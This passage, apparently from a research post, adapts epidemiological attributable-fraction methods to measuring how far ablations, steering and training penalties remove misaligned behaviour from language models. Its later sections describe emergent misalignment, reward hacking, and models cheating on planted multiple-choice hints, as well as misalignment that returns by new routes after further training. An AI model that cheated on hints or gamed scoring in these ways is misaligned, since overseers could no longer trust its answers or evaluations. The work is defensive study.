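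The share removed is negative when an intervention causes more harmful runs than it prevents. Even when the share is positive, the intervention may have caused new harm. An intervention that prevents 50 of 100 harmful runs and causes none has the same net effect as one that prevents 90 and causes 40, but the second makes the model unsafe on 40 inputs that it used to handle well.

Epidemiologists can rarely observe the two groups separately, so they often assume that one is empty. Steen and colleagues, for example, assume that no patient benefits from catching an infection in the hospital. The corresponding assumption for a model would be that a component never prevents harm, which is risky given Li and colleagues' result.

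To count the two groups directly, a researcher has to pair each run with the run that would have happened without the intervention. Greedy decoding makes this possible, since any difference between the two answers must come from the intervention. Ordinary sampling with shared random numbers allows only rough pairing, and independent sampling allows none. If 100 prompts each lead to harm in 20% of runs, two independently sampled passes through the unchanged model will differ in whether harm occurs on about 32 prompts, with about 16 going from harmful to harmless and 16 the other way.

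The overall fraction depends only on the rates of harmful runs with and without the intervention. These rates also limit how many harmful runs the intervention can have prevented or caused. If 21 of 50 prompts lead to harmful runs without the intervention and 9 do with it, the intervention prevented between 12 and 21 harmful runs and caused at most 9.

Even when single runs can't be paired, researchers should compare the arms prompt by prompt. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce harm in every arm, and this shared variation cancels out of the differences. By Miller's formula, if the two arms' results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison by prompt halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's own worked example puts the reduction at a third, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

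### Working through one ablation

Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions followed most of this procedure. It used 100 requests that conflict mildly with a model's usual values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama sometimes complied and sometimes "derailed", which usually meant asking a question instead of answering. A panel of language models labeled the responses.

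Jalal-Kamali computed the direction from half of the items, using activations from layer 40 just before the model began its answer. Jalal-Kamali then tested the ablation on the other half, swapped the halves and repeated the experiment. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Decoding was greedy, so the answers can be paired item by item.

| | One half | Other half | Together |
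|---|---|---|---|
| Derailed without the ablation | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 44 of 100 |
| Derailed with the ablation | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 14 of 100 |
| Items that stopped derailing | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Items that started derailing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraction removed | 57% | 78% | 68% |
| 95% interval | 24% to 76% | 53% to 90% | 50% to 80% |

The paper gives the counts, and the fractions and intervals follow from them. The fraction removed is 1 minus the ratio of the two rates, so an interval for the ratio also gives one for the fraction. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, show how to calculate it on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

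√[(items that stopped + items that started) / (cases without the ablation × cases with it)].

For the half in which derailed answers fell from 21 to 9, the standard error of the log ratio is √[16 / (21 × 9)] = 0.29. The ratio is 9/21 = 0.43, and its 95% interval runs from 0.43 × e^(−1.96 × 0.29) to 0.43 × e^(1.96 × 0.29), or 0.24 to 0.76. Subtracting these limits from 1 gives a 95% interval of 24% to 76% for the share of derailed answers that the ablation removed. Without the pairing, the formula for separate groups in *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* gives a wider interval, 16% to 78%.

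The intervals for the two halves overlap a great deal, so the difference between 57% and 78% may well be due to chance. The intervals are also only approximate. Hirji and Fagerland recommend their calculations for more than 50 pairs and data that are not too sparse, but each half has exactly 50 pairs, and one half has no items that started derailing.

To check that the ablation had an effect at all, Jalal-Kamali used McNemar's exact test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, explain that the test ignores every pair in which nothing changed. If the ablation had no effect on the rate, each changed item would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. In one half, 16 items changed and only 2 of them started derailing. The chance of a split at least this uneven in 16 tosses is

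2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 0.004.

In the other half, all 18 items that changed did so in the same way, which would happen by chance about 8 times in a million (2 / 2¹⁸). For the random direction, 3 items in one half stopped derailing and 1 started. A split at least that uneven happens by chance 62.5% of the time.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact test because it is too conservative. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in about 5% of cases, but the exact test does so in barely more than 3%, even with 100 pairs. They recommend a variant called the mid-p test, which would lower the p-value from 0.004 to about 0.002. The choice doesn't change Jalal-Kamali's conclusion, but it could matter for a weaker intervention tested on 50 prompts. Neither version measures the size of the effect. A p-value of 0.004 is strong evidence that the ablation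 had an effect, but the same data are compatible with it removing only a quarter of the behavior.

### When no harmful runs remain

The most impressive result a defense can have is no harmful runs. Doctors have a simple rule for interpreting such results. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications in n patients that their true complication rate could still be as high as 3/n, when n is greater than 30.

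The rule follows from the chance of seeing no harmful runs among n independent runs, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one harmful run. After 100 clean runs, the true rate may still be about 3%.

The importance of that 3% depends on the rate without the defense. If the earlier rate is well known, 100 clean runs show at least the following:

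| Rate without the defense | Smallest fraction removed, after 0 of 100 | Clean runs needed to show that 90% is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 150 |
| 5% | 40% | 600 |
| 2% | none | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | none | 30,000 |

Jalal-Kamali calculates that 100 items have an 87% chance of revealing at least one case of a behavior that occurs 2% of the time. An unprotected model would therefore pass the test 13% of the time, so a pass is compatible with a defense that does nothing.

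The rule assumes that the runs are independent, but 100 runs on ten prompts are not. Suppose some prompts in the target distribution always lead to harm and the rest never do. Ten samples per prompt then provide no more information than one, and the harmful rate could be as high as 26% even if all ten prompts are clean. The limit is also much looser for any one type of input. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients. If only 20 of the 100 runs concern medical questions, the harmful rate on those questions could be as high as 14%.

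A clean result also depends on how well the judge detects harmful answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of studies with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A judge that misses half of the harmful answers both with and without the defense barely changes the fraction removed, because both rates are too low by the same factor. But if the defense makes harmful answers subtler, the judge may catch all of them without the defense and only half with it, which makes the measured fraction too high. In that case, the true rate after 100 clean runs could be as high as 6% instead of 3%, and the defense could have removed as little as 70% of an original 20% rate.

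False positives make a good defense look worse than it is. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, a defense that eliminates the behavior will still appear to leave it in 2% of answers.

### Partial interventions

A defense may weaken a mechanism without disabling it, or work in only some runs. Similarly, public health programs rarely eliminate an exposure. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* warns that the attributable fraction therefore usually overstates what a program can achieve. For example, no program can persuade everyone to stop smoking, and former smokers may remain at higher risk than people who never smoked. A model with one component ablated may likewise remain more harmful than one that never had the harmful training, because that training changes many components and the other changes remain.

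The generalized impact fraction replaces elimination with any other change in exposure. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* defines it as the proportional reduction in disease if exposure fell to some alternative level. In terms of average risks,

impact fraction = 1 − (average risk at the new exposure levels / average risk at the current levels).

For some risk factors, such as cholesterol, the lowest sensible level isn't zero, because nobody can live without any. Similarly, when components have a steady background level of activity, like the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment, it can make more sense to reduce their activity to a normal level than to zero.

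Suppose a feature is inactive in 70% of runs, moderately active in 20% and strongly active in 10%, and that 5%, 20% and 60% of the runs at these levels are harmful. The overall rate of harm is 3.5 + 4 + 6 = 13.5%. A defense that caps the feature at the moderate level would lower the rate to 3.5 + 6 = 9.5%, which removes 30% of the harmful runs. Switching the feature off would lower the rate to 5% and remove 63%.

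*Nonparametric Estimation of the Potential Impact Fraction and Population Attributable Fraction* (2022) describes such a change as a transformation of the current exposure, for example a cap. In *Role of age in the association of chronic conditions and multimorbidity*, the transformation halves the number of people with chronic conditions. This is estimated to reduce new cases of disability in everyday activities by 13.7% at age 50.

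These predictions assume that a run whose exposure is lowered has the same risk as runs already at that level. This can fail in a model. Another mechanism may be active in the same runs where the feature is strongly active, so capping the feature would help less than the formula predicts. A backup mechanism can also grow stronger as the main one weakens, as Gong and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The formula is therefore most useful for choosing which partial defenses to test. Once researchers have run a defended model, they can use its actual rate of the behavior to calculate the fraction removed.

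A defense that works in half of the runs is also different from one that works at half strength in every run. If a defense disables mechanism A in a random half of the 1,000 runs, it removes about half of the 45%, or 22.5%. But halving A's activity in every run could remove anywhere from none to all of the 45%, depending on how active A must be to cause harm.

Jalal-Kamali measured how the effect grows with strength by steering the model along the clarification direction. Without steering, 40% of answers were derailed. Steering against the direction at strengths of 3, 6 and 12 lowered the rate to 16%, 4% and 0%, removing 60%, 90% and 100% of the behavior. The weakest steering had about the same effect as removing the direction altogether on that half of the items.

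The strongest push was about as large as the activations, which have a typical size of 12.1 at that layer. It probably did more than cancel the direction's usual contribution, since ablation also cancels that contribution but left 9 derailed answers. The figure of 100% also comes from only 50 items. The true rate of derailed answers under this push could still be about 6%, in which case it removed roughly 85% of the behavior.

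### What the removal costs

An intervention can remove 100% of a behavior by destroying the model's general abilities, so researchers should report the fraction removed along with how much ability the model lost.

Incoherent answers can inflate the fraction removed. Vetter and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it is coherent, which is reasonable because nonsense is rarely harmful. Under this rule, an intervention that turns a random half of all answers into nonsense and leaves the rest unchanged would lower a misalignment rate of 20% to 10%. The fraction removed would be 50%, although the intervention did nothing specific to misalignment and the rate among coherent answers would still be 20%. Researchers can detect this by reporting the rate among all answers and the rate among coherent answers.

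Researchers who steer a model often limit incoherent answers to 10%, but that limit is too loose if the harmful behavior is rare. Li and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time, so an intervention could turn all of them into nonsense and stay within the limit. With paired runs, researchers can check for this by counting how many of the formerly harmful answers became good and how many became useless.

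Jalal-Kamali reports that the steered answers stayed fluent and on topic even at the strongest settings, but did not test whether the model lost other abilities. The ablation removes helpful questions along with unhelpful ones. For example, a question may help a person who asks for an unkind message more than immediate compliance would.

A test of other abilities should use the same three arms and have its own interval. If a model scores 80% on a test of 164 questions, the size of the coding test HumanEval, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so finding no significant loss doesn't rule out a loss of several points. Comparing the arms question by question narrows the interval, but the test will still miss a small loss in an ability it doesn't cover.

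## The share of a behavior that a mechanism helped to produce

In the 1,000-run example, mechanism A is complete in 75% of the harmful runs, but blocking it removes only 45% of them. In 60 runs, mechanism B is complete too and can produce the harmful answer without A, but A may still have helped to produce it.

### Excess cases and etiologic cases

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) defines an excess case as one that would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one that the exposure helped to cause, even if the patient would have fallen ill later in the same period anyway. Etiologic cases therefore include all excess cases. For a language model, the etiologic fraction corresponds to the fraction involved, which is the share of harmful runs that a mechanism helped to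 produce.

In one of their examples, a machine gun kills a soldier in the First World War ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, even though the shell would otherwise have killed him.

In another example, 24 soldiers develop leukemia within 20 years of a nuclear weapons test, and 18 of them would have developed it in that time without the radiation. If the radiation caused six of the cases and had no effect on the other 18, the excess and etiologic fractions are both 25%. If it instead made all 24 cases occur five years sooner, moving six of them into the 20-year period, the excess fraction is still 25%, but the etiologic fraction is 100% because the radiation contributed to every case.

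Both explanations predict 24 cases with the radiation and 18 without it, so neither a perfect comparison group nor a larger study could distinguish them. Removing an exposure shows how many cases it prevents, but not whether the exposure had helped to produce the cases that would have occurred anyway. For this reason, *Attributable fraction and related measures* (Suzuki and Yamamoto, 2023) describes a positive attributable fraction as only a lower bound on the etiologic fraction.

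The bound can be very loose if the exposure also prevents some cases. In a hypothetical population in Suzuki (2025), *Unraveling Causality*, eliminating the exposure would reduce the number of cases by only 8.5%, but 42.4% of the people with the disease would not have had it without the exposure. The net reduction is small because the exposure protects other people. Similarly, if a model component causes harmful behavior in some runs and prevents it in others, the fraction removed could be near zero even though the component helps to produce much of that behavior.

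The distinction can decide a lawsuit. Greenland and Robins discuss legislation that would fully compensate plaintiffs only if the probability that the exposure induced their disease was above 50%. In *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, Glymour (2013) applies the standard formula to leukemia deaths among children in southern Utah who had high exposure to fallout from nuclear tests, and gets 37.6%. But Glymour shows that, if the exposure is independent of the other causes, this formula gives the probability that the exposure alone caused the death. It leaves out deaths in which fallout and another cause were both active and each was enough to cause the death, so fallout could have been involved in more than half of the deaths.

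### Which cause was complete first

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, restate the distinction between etiologic and excess cases in terms of sufficient causes. A case is etiologic if the first sufficient cause to become complete includes the exposure. It is also an excess case if no sufficient cause without the exposure becomes complete later in the study.

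They illustrate this with an invented study of liver cancer, in which 100 people carry a certain gene deletion and 100 otherwise identical people don't. There are two pies for the disease, and the deletion is a slice in one of them. After 12 years, five carriers and three non-carriers have liver cancer. The five carriers' histories give three different percentages:

| What the researcher counts | Carriers with cancer | Share |
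|---|---|---|
| Would not have had cancer without the deletion | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| The pie with the deletion was complete first | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| The pie with the deletion was complete at some point | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The fourth carrier in the last row got cancer from the other pie before the pie with the deletion was complete, so the deletion did not contribute to that cancer. Greenland and Robins likewise point out that the people susceptible to an exposure can outnumber its etiologic cases.

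Mechanism A's 45% corresponds to the 40% in this table, and its 75% corresponds to the 80%. The share of harmful runs that A helped to produce is from 45% to 75%, depending on how many of the 60 runs where both mechanisms were complete it contributed to. If A contributed to the harmful answer in 40 of them, it was involved in 130 of the 200 harmful runs, or 65%.

If A and B are the only mechanisms, researchers can find both limits just by blocking each one. Blocking A prevents 90 harmful runs, which is the lower limit. Blocking B leaves 150 harmful runs, which A must be able to produce by itself, so 150 is the upper limit. The upper limit will be too high if A is partly a backup that becomes active only when B is blocked. The lower limit can be wrong if the method for blocking A also damages B.

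### Whether layers and tokens can stand in for time

To narrow the range, a researcher has to find out what happened inside the 60 runs. In a patient, the disease begins when the first causal pie is complete, so timing determines which mechanism produced it. A language model also works in order, layer by layer within each token and then token by token. Gatto and Campbell don't discuss language models, and whether this order can replace time depends on how a model produces its answer.

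The order of tokens is a fairly good guide to which of two mechanisms produced a behavior. Suppose mechanism A makes the model agree with a user's false claim in its first sentence, and mechanism B would make it agree in the third. A produced the sycophantic answer, because the answer was already sycophantic before B had any effect and later tokens can't change the words already written.

This requires a rule for when an answer becomes harmful. Judges usually score whole answers, but a researcher could have the judge score the text after each sentence. An answer can also stop being harmful as it continues, whereas death is permanent. If the model withdraws its agreement in the second sentence and B restores it in the third, the final answer is harmful because of B.

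The fraction removed also depends on the length of the answer. Greenland and Robins consider Americans born in 1860 who developed the nervous-system symptoms of rabies. Rabies killed all of them, but over 120 years its excess fraction is zero, because they would all have died within that time anyway. Similarly, if B has more chances to act in a longer answer, blocking A will remove a smaller fraction of the behavior, even if A still acts first in just as many runs.

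The order of layers is a much poorer substitute for time. Suppose A acts in layer 10 and B in layer 20 on the same token. Both add to the same running total, and the program chooses the token only after the last layer, so the outcome has not occurred when A finishes. If either contribution alone is enough to produce that token, the choice is overdetermined, and acting first does not make A more of a cause than B.

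An earlier mechanism has priority as the cause of a behavior if it keeps the later one from acting, as when the later one is a backup. But a later layer can reverse what an earlier one added, and then a mechanism in the later layers may have produced the answer. Researchers therefore need to measure how much each mechanism contributed to the final token scores and test whether that contribution would have been enough to produce the answer without the other mechanism.

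If each contribution was enough on its own, whether a run counts toward both mechanisms depends on the definition. Suzuki distinguishes cases in which the exposure "sped up" the outcome from cases in which it was the "actual cause". When two mechanisms act on the same token, neither speeds up the outcome. But the fraction involved includes every run that a mechanism helped to produce, so it is natural to count the run for both. If all 60 runs are of this kind, A was involved in 75% of the harmful runs and B in 55%.

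A defender who only wants to know whether the harmful answer would still occur needs the fraction removed. The fraction involved is more useful for deciding what to investigate. Gatto and Campbell describe a population in which most liver cancer comes from a causal pie that contains aflatoxin, a toxin in food. Because many people later complete another pie that contains alcohol, a study could miss aflatoxin's effect. If health officials then reduced drinking, they would prevent few cancers. Developers could make the same mistake if they dismissed mechanism A because removing it had little effect, and then blocked only B.

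### Why single fractions need not add up to 100%

The fractions removed by blocking A alone and B alone add up to 70%. Other arrangements of two components give quite different sums, even when blocking both always removes everything:

| How the harmful runs arise | Removed by blocking A | Removed by blocking B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000-run example | 45% | 25% | 70% |
| Either is enough, and both are complete in every harmful run | 0% | 0% | 0% |
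| Every harmful run needs both | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Half need both, and either is enough in the other half | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A run that needs both components counts toward both fractions, while a run in which either is enough counts toward neither. The gap between the sum and the effect of blocking both is

sum of single fractions − fraction removed by blocking both = (rate with both − rate with only A − rate with only B + rate with neither) / rate with both.

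The expression in brackets is the easier test of whether two causes share a pie. In the example, it equals −60 runs out of 200, which accounts for the 30% missing from the sum. Two components may not work separately even if their shares sum to exactly 100%, because joint causation and redundancy can cancel out, as in the last row of the table.

Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, gives an example in which the shares of disease cases prevented by removing each of two exposures alone add up to more than 100%. Each exposure multiplies the risk of the disease by nine. A quarter of the population has neither exposure and a 1% risk, half has one exposure and a 9% risk, and a quarter has both and an 81% risk, so the average risk is 25%. Removing either exposure would lower the average to 5%, which prevents 80% of cases. These two shares add up to 160%, but removing both exposures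 would lower the average to 1%, which prevents 96% of cases.

Shares that sum to less than 100% do not show that a mechanism is missing. In the 1,000-run example, the shares for A and B sum to 70%, but blocking both prevents all 200 harmful runs, so no third mechanism accounts for the other 30%. Levine describes a similar mistake about breast cancer, where people have taken an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major risk factors to mean that scientists do not understand the other 75% of the disease. To find out whether a third mechanism exists, researchers have to block both known mechanisms together.

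### Dividing the total between mechanisms

Sometimes people still want shares that add up to the total. For example, asbestos and smoking may together cause a lung cancer that neither would have caused alone, and a court may have to decide how much each responsible party pays. Greenland and Robins call this "a legal rather than a scientific problem", because the whole case is attributable to each exposure. Epidemiologists have nevertheless developed a standard way to divide a total among causes.

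It starts with sequential fractions. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define these as the further reduction in disease from removing one risk factor after others are already gone, as a share of the original cases. For two factors, Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, give the formula

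sequential fraction for B after A = fraction removed by blocking both − fraction removed by blocking A.

The average attributable fraction is the mean of a factor's sequential fractions over all possible orders. In the 1,000-run example, the results are:

| Order of blocking | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 45% | 55% |
| B, then A | 75% | 25% |
| Average | 60% | 40% |

Each row adds up to 100% because both orders end with the same two mechanisms blocked. This holds for ablations but may not hold for retraining the model, since training against A and then B may produce different weights from training against B and then A.

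A's fraction involved lies between its two sequential fractions, 45% and 75%. Their average, 60%, comes from crediting A with half of the 60 shared runs. That split is only a convention, because A may have helped to produce all of those runs or none of them.

Sequential fractions are useful when someone plans to intervene in steps. For esophageal cancer in a French region, Benichou estimates that eliminating heavier drinking would prevent 70.9% of cases, and then eliminating heavier smoking would prevent another 15.3%. In the opposite order, eliminating heavier smoking would prevent 32.4%, and then eliminating heavier drinking would prevent another 53.8%. Benichou notes that there is little point in further steps once the additional gains become very small. That advice can fail badly for redundant mechanisms. If both mechanisms are complete in every harmful run, blocking the first doesn't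 reduce the harmful behavior at all, even though blocking the second as well would eliminate it.

Researchers should measure each step by rerunning the model with the earlier mechanisms blocked. Ferguson and colleagues (2020) explain that removing one risk factor prevents some cases before the next factor is removed, and can also change the remaining factors, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. Calculations often include only the prevented cases, so in a model they would miss any backup mechanism that becomes stronger when the main one is blocked.

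The average is helpful when the order of removal is arbitrary and there are many factors to compare. Ten risk factors for stroke can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so Ferguson and colleagues sampled 10,000. Removing all ten would prevent an estimated 88.6% of strokes. The average attributes 23.0 of those percentage points to high blood pressure and 19.5 to physical inactivity. For a language model, the average could help rank components for further study. The average gives some credit to a redundant component even when removing it alone has no effect.

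But the 60% average for A doesn't predict the result of any single intervention. Blocking A removes 45% of the original harmful runs if B is intact and 75% if B is already blocked. The average is also 50% for each component both when every harmful run needs the two together and when both are complete in every run and either alone is enough. Blocking one component would prevent all the harmful runs in the first case and none in the second.

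The average also does not show which mechanism contributed more to the behavior. In Gong and colleagues' experiment on the drink task, removing the name movers and the eight backups together lowered the margin by 1.30. The average credits are nearly equal, at 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups, even though the name movers directly contribute more than four times as much in the intact model.

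The credit can even depend on how researchers group the components, although the model and its harmful runs stay the same. Suppose mechanism A consists of two heads and needs both. If researchers treat the two heads and B as three separate components and average over the orders of removing them, the heads together get 55% of the credit instead of 60%, and B gets 45% instead of 40%. In the 60 shared runs, either head can now be removed before B, so removing B is more often the step that prevents the harmful answer.

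## When further training finds another route

The fraction of harmful behavior an intervention removes applies to a model whose weights stay fixed. Further training changes the weights, and a mechanism that previously had no part in the behavior can start to produce it.

A researcher can find a backup mechanism by removing the main one and running the model again, because the backup is already in the model. This test can't find a mechanism that develops only in later training. In terms of Rothman's pies, ablation works on the pies a model already has, but training can add new ones, so a blocking set that covers every sufficient cause today may miss one later. People often continue to train a model after its release, especially if its weights are public, so developers have to expect this.

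### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from one narrow subject to unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues produced it by training models on insecure code. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained only on such code that answered "Hey, I feel bored" by suggesting expired medications.

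A model trained on insecure code or bad financial advice could learn to produce it through a general tendency to give harmful answers, but the training data doesn't require that tendency. The model could instead learn a bad habit limited to that subject. Researchers can therefore try to block the general tendency while the model still learns the narrow task.

The effect varies between models and between tests. He and colleagues found it weak in Qwen3-4B, a small model, and ran their main experiments on the larger GPT-OSS-20B. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* looked for it in open models that had learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The models learned to do this consistently but showed severe misalignment on only some evaluations.

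### How BLOCK-EM chooses the features to block

Ustaomeroglu and Qu started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave no misaligned answers to their 29 test prompts. After they trained it for one pass through 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, 40% of its answers were misaligned. They compared the model before and after training to find which features had caused the misalignment.

They used a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations at layer 20 of 32 with about 131,000 features. They ran both models on 44 other prompts and picked the 250 features whose average activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most. Many of these had probably changed without affecting misalignment, so they tested each one by steering. In the induction test, they pushed the feature in the original model in the direction the harmful training had moved it and checked whether misaligned answers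 appeared. In the repair test, they pushed it the opposite way in the misaligned model and checked whether misaligned answers became rarer. For the most promising features, they varied the strength of the push while keeping incoherent answers within the usual 10% limit. They then chose the 20 features that repaired the most misalignment among those that could also induce it.

Choosing features with the steering tests made a large difference. Penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 features that had moved the most reduced it only partly. But both tests steer one feature at a time, so when either of two features is enough to cause misalignment, the repair test can miss both. The 20 chosen features could therefore all be causes without forming a blocking set.

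### The penalty and its results

The training objective adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training answers:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token of the answer is

max(0, current activity − original activity)².

Suppose a feature that rises with misalignment has an activity of 2.0 in the frozen original model. If training raises the activity to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25, and if training lowers it to 1.5, the penalty is zero. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the calculation is reversed, so the penalty applies when training lowers the activity. The method was much less effective when the rising and falling labels were randomly swapped among features.

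On the 29 test prompts, a penalty strength of 1,000 lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 40% to 21%. A strength of 100,000 lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. The penalty changes only the layers up to layer 20, so the later layers can adapt around it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence.

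The 93% average reduction over six fields was achieved with a penalty strength of 13,000 and the same 20 features in every field, although the search for those features had used only financial advice. Incoherent answers became 2.72 percentage points more common. Task performance, which here means giving the kind of bad advice in the training data, fell by 4.14% relative to training without the penalty. The penalty also gave a better trade-off between misalignment and task performance than four other methods, including steering the finished model and a general penalty on drift from the original model's outputs.

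The number of blocked features mattered more than any particular one. As Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13, but blocking only the three features added between 10 and 13 had little effect. This pattern would make sense if several features can replace one another, so that training can use another one until most of them are blocked, or if the features are ADDERs with a cutoff, as in Yavuz's neuron experiment.

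Larger sets did better still. With 42 features drawn from several searches, the average reduction was between 95% and 98% (the paper gives different figures in different places), and the model learned its narrow task better than it did without any penalty. But combining a large set with a strong penalty could destabilize training.

### The misalignment returns

These results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misaligned answers gradually came back, even with a strong penalty. With a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes, compared with 40% after one pass without a penalty. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one model trained for twice as long, but the penalty had clearly lost much of its effect.

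The model became misaligned even though the blocked features had not become active again. The penalty stayed near zero for the whole run, which means those features hardly moved toward misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The 20 features may have changed their function during training, so that the penalty no longer acted on what it was meant to block.
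- Misalignment may have moved to other features at layer 20 that the penalty did not cover.
- The layers after layer 20, which the penalty doesn't reach, may have learned to produce misaligned answers from activations that looked normal.

The evidence that the 20 features kept their function is fairly weak. The autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations well after the longer training, which shows that its 131,000 features together still described the activations. But any one of the 20 could have taken on a different role. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also cite earlier work in which such features kept their function through ordinary instruction training.

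The evidence about the later layers is better. Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, so its return doesn't require changes in those layers. But freezing them improved results in the one-pass experiments, which suggests that these layers may contribute when they are free to change.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used activation patching to help locate the new route. They copied the original model's activations for the prompt into the model whose misalignment had returned, one layer at a time, and then let it answer normally. Copying them at early layers reduced misalignment more than copying them at late layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu rightly treat this as weak evidence, because an early patch also changes the input to more of the later layers.

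The other experiment gave a much clearer result. The researchers replaced the activations at layer 20, at every token of the answer, with those the original model would have had on the same text. None of the answers were misaligned or incoherent, and the model refused to answer in only 2% of cases. The later layers kept all their new weights, so they can't produce the misalignment without something that reaches them through layer 20.

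But this patch replaces the whole layer, so it doesn't show which features at layer 20 carry the misalignment. To look for them, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search, comparing the original model with the one whose misalignment had returned. They found 20 features that could still steer misalignment, though less strongly than the first 20. The misalignment a feature induces plus the misalignment it repairs averaged 14 percentage points for the new features and 24 for the old ones.

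Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained again with a penalty on 100 features drawn from both searches. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 features at every penalty strength and throughout the longer training. This fits the explanation they favor, that misalignment had moved to features outside the original 20. However, the new set was also five times as large, and in their one-pass experiments the size of a set mattered much more than which search its features came from. A set of 100 features from the first search alone might have done as well. Comparing the two sets would show whether the new features were especially important.

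It is also unclear how much of the new route existed before the longer training. The induction test steers the original model, before any harmful training. If the newly found features induce misalignment there, the original model could already turn them into misaligned answers, and the longer training only had to learn to activate them. We can't tell whether they do from the average of 14 points, because it combines induction with repair. One could test for a backup route by taking the model trained without a penalty, holding the first 20 features at their original levels while it runs, and counting the misaligned answers that remain. Further training would not be needed to explain those answers.

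### Suppression that survives later training

BLOCK-EM is meant to prevent a behavior while a model is learning it. He et al. study how to correct a model that already shows the behavior, and whether the correction survives later training. They made two kinds of test model. One cheats on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contains a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher has given the answer as (E), the model picks the hinted answer even though it is wrong. The other was trained on insecure code and gives harmful answers to a wide range of questions, with no particular trigger.

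The cheating rate is the share of questions on which a model switches to the planted answer when given the hint, counting only questions it answers correctly without the hint. For GPT-OSS-20B, this rate was 26.1% before any training on cheating and 70.3% afterward. In the insecure-code model, 29.5% of answers were misaligned.

The main comparison is between three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. PEARL, which He and colleagues introduce, is GRPO with extra practice at recovering from answers that have started to go wrong. They also tried training the model to make its old bad answers less likely. On Qwen3-4B this nearly eliminated cheating, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions with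 hints.

After suppression, the researchers trained the models further, either on unrelated reasoning problems or on more of the data that had caused the behavior. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rates were:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Cheating after 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Cheating after 2,000 more examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
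| Misaligned answers after suppression | 3.83% | 3.15% | 1.02% |
| Misaligned answers after 18,000 more examples of insecure code | 14.82% | 6.28% | under 2% |

Supervised fine-tuning at first cut the rate of misaligned answers by 87% from its starting value of 29.5%. After training on additional insecure code, the rate was only 50% below that starting value.

The two kinds of further training test different things. More examples of cheating can teach a model to cheat again, even if the suppression had completely removed the tendency. The original 2,000 examples had raised cheating by 44 percentage points. A similar number raised it by 30 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 20 after PEARL, so both methods seem to have made the model harder to corrupt than it was originally.

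The reasoning problems contain no cheating, so a rise after training on them is better evidence that part of the old behavior remained. The rises are small in absolute terms. For supervised fine-tuning, 5.9% and 11.1%, both averages over three training runs, correspond to about 7 and 12 questions in each test. Misalignment from insecure code hardly changed after training on reasoning problems.

PEARL was not always the most durable method. On Qwen3-4B, it matched supervised fine-tuning after training on 500 more examples of cheating, but supervised fine-tuning held up better after 2,000. He et al. suggest that good answers to prompts with hints address this kind of cheating directly. PEARL's advantage was largest for models that misbehave without a particular trigger, for which no such targeted examples exist.

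### Why practice at recovering helps

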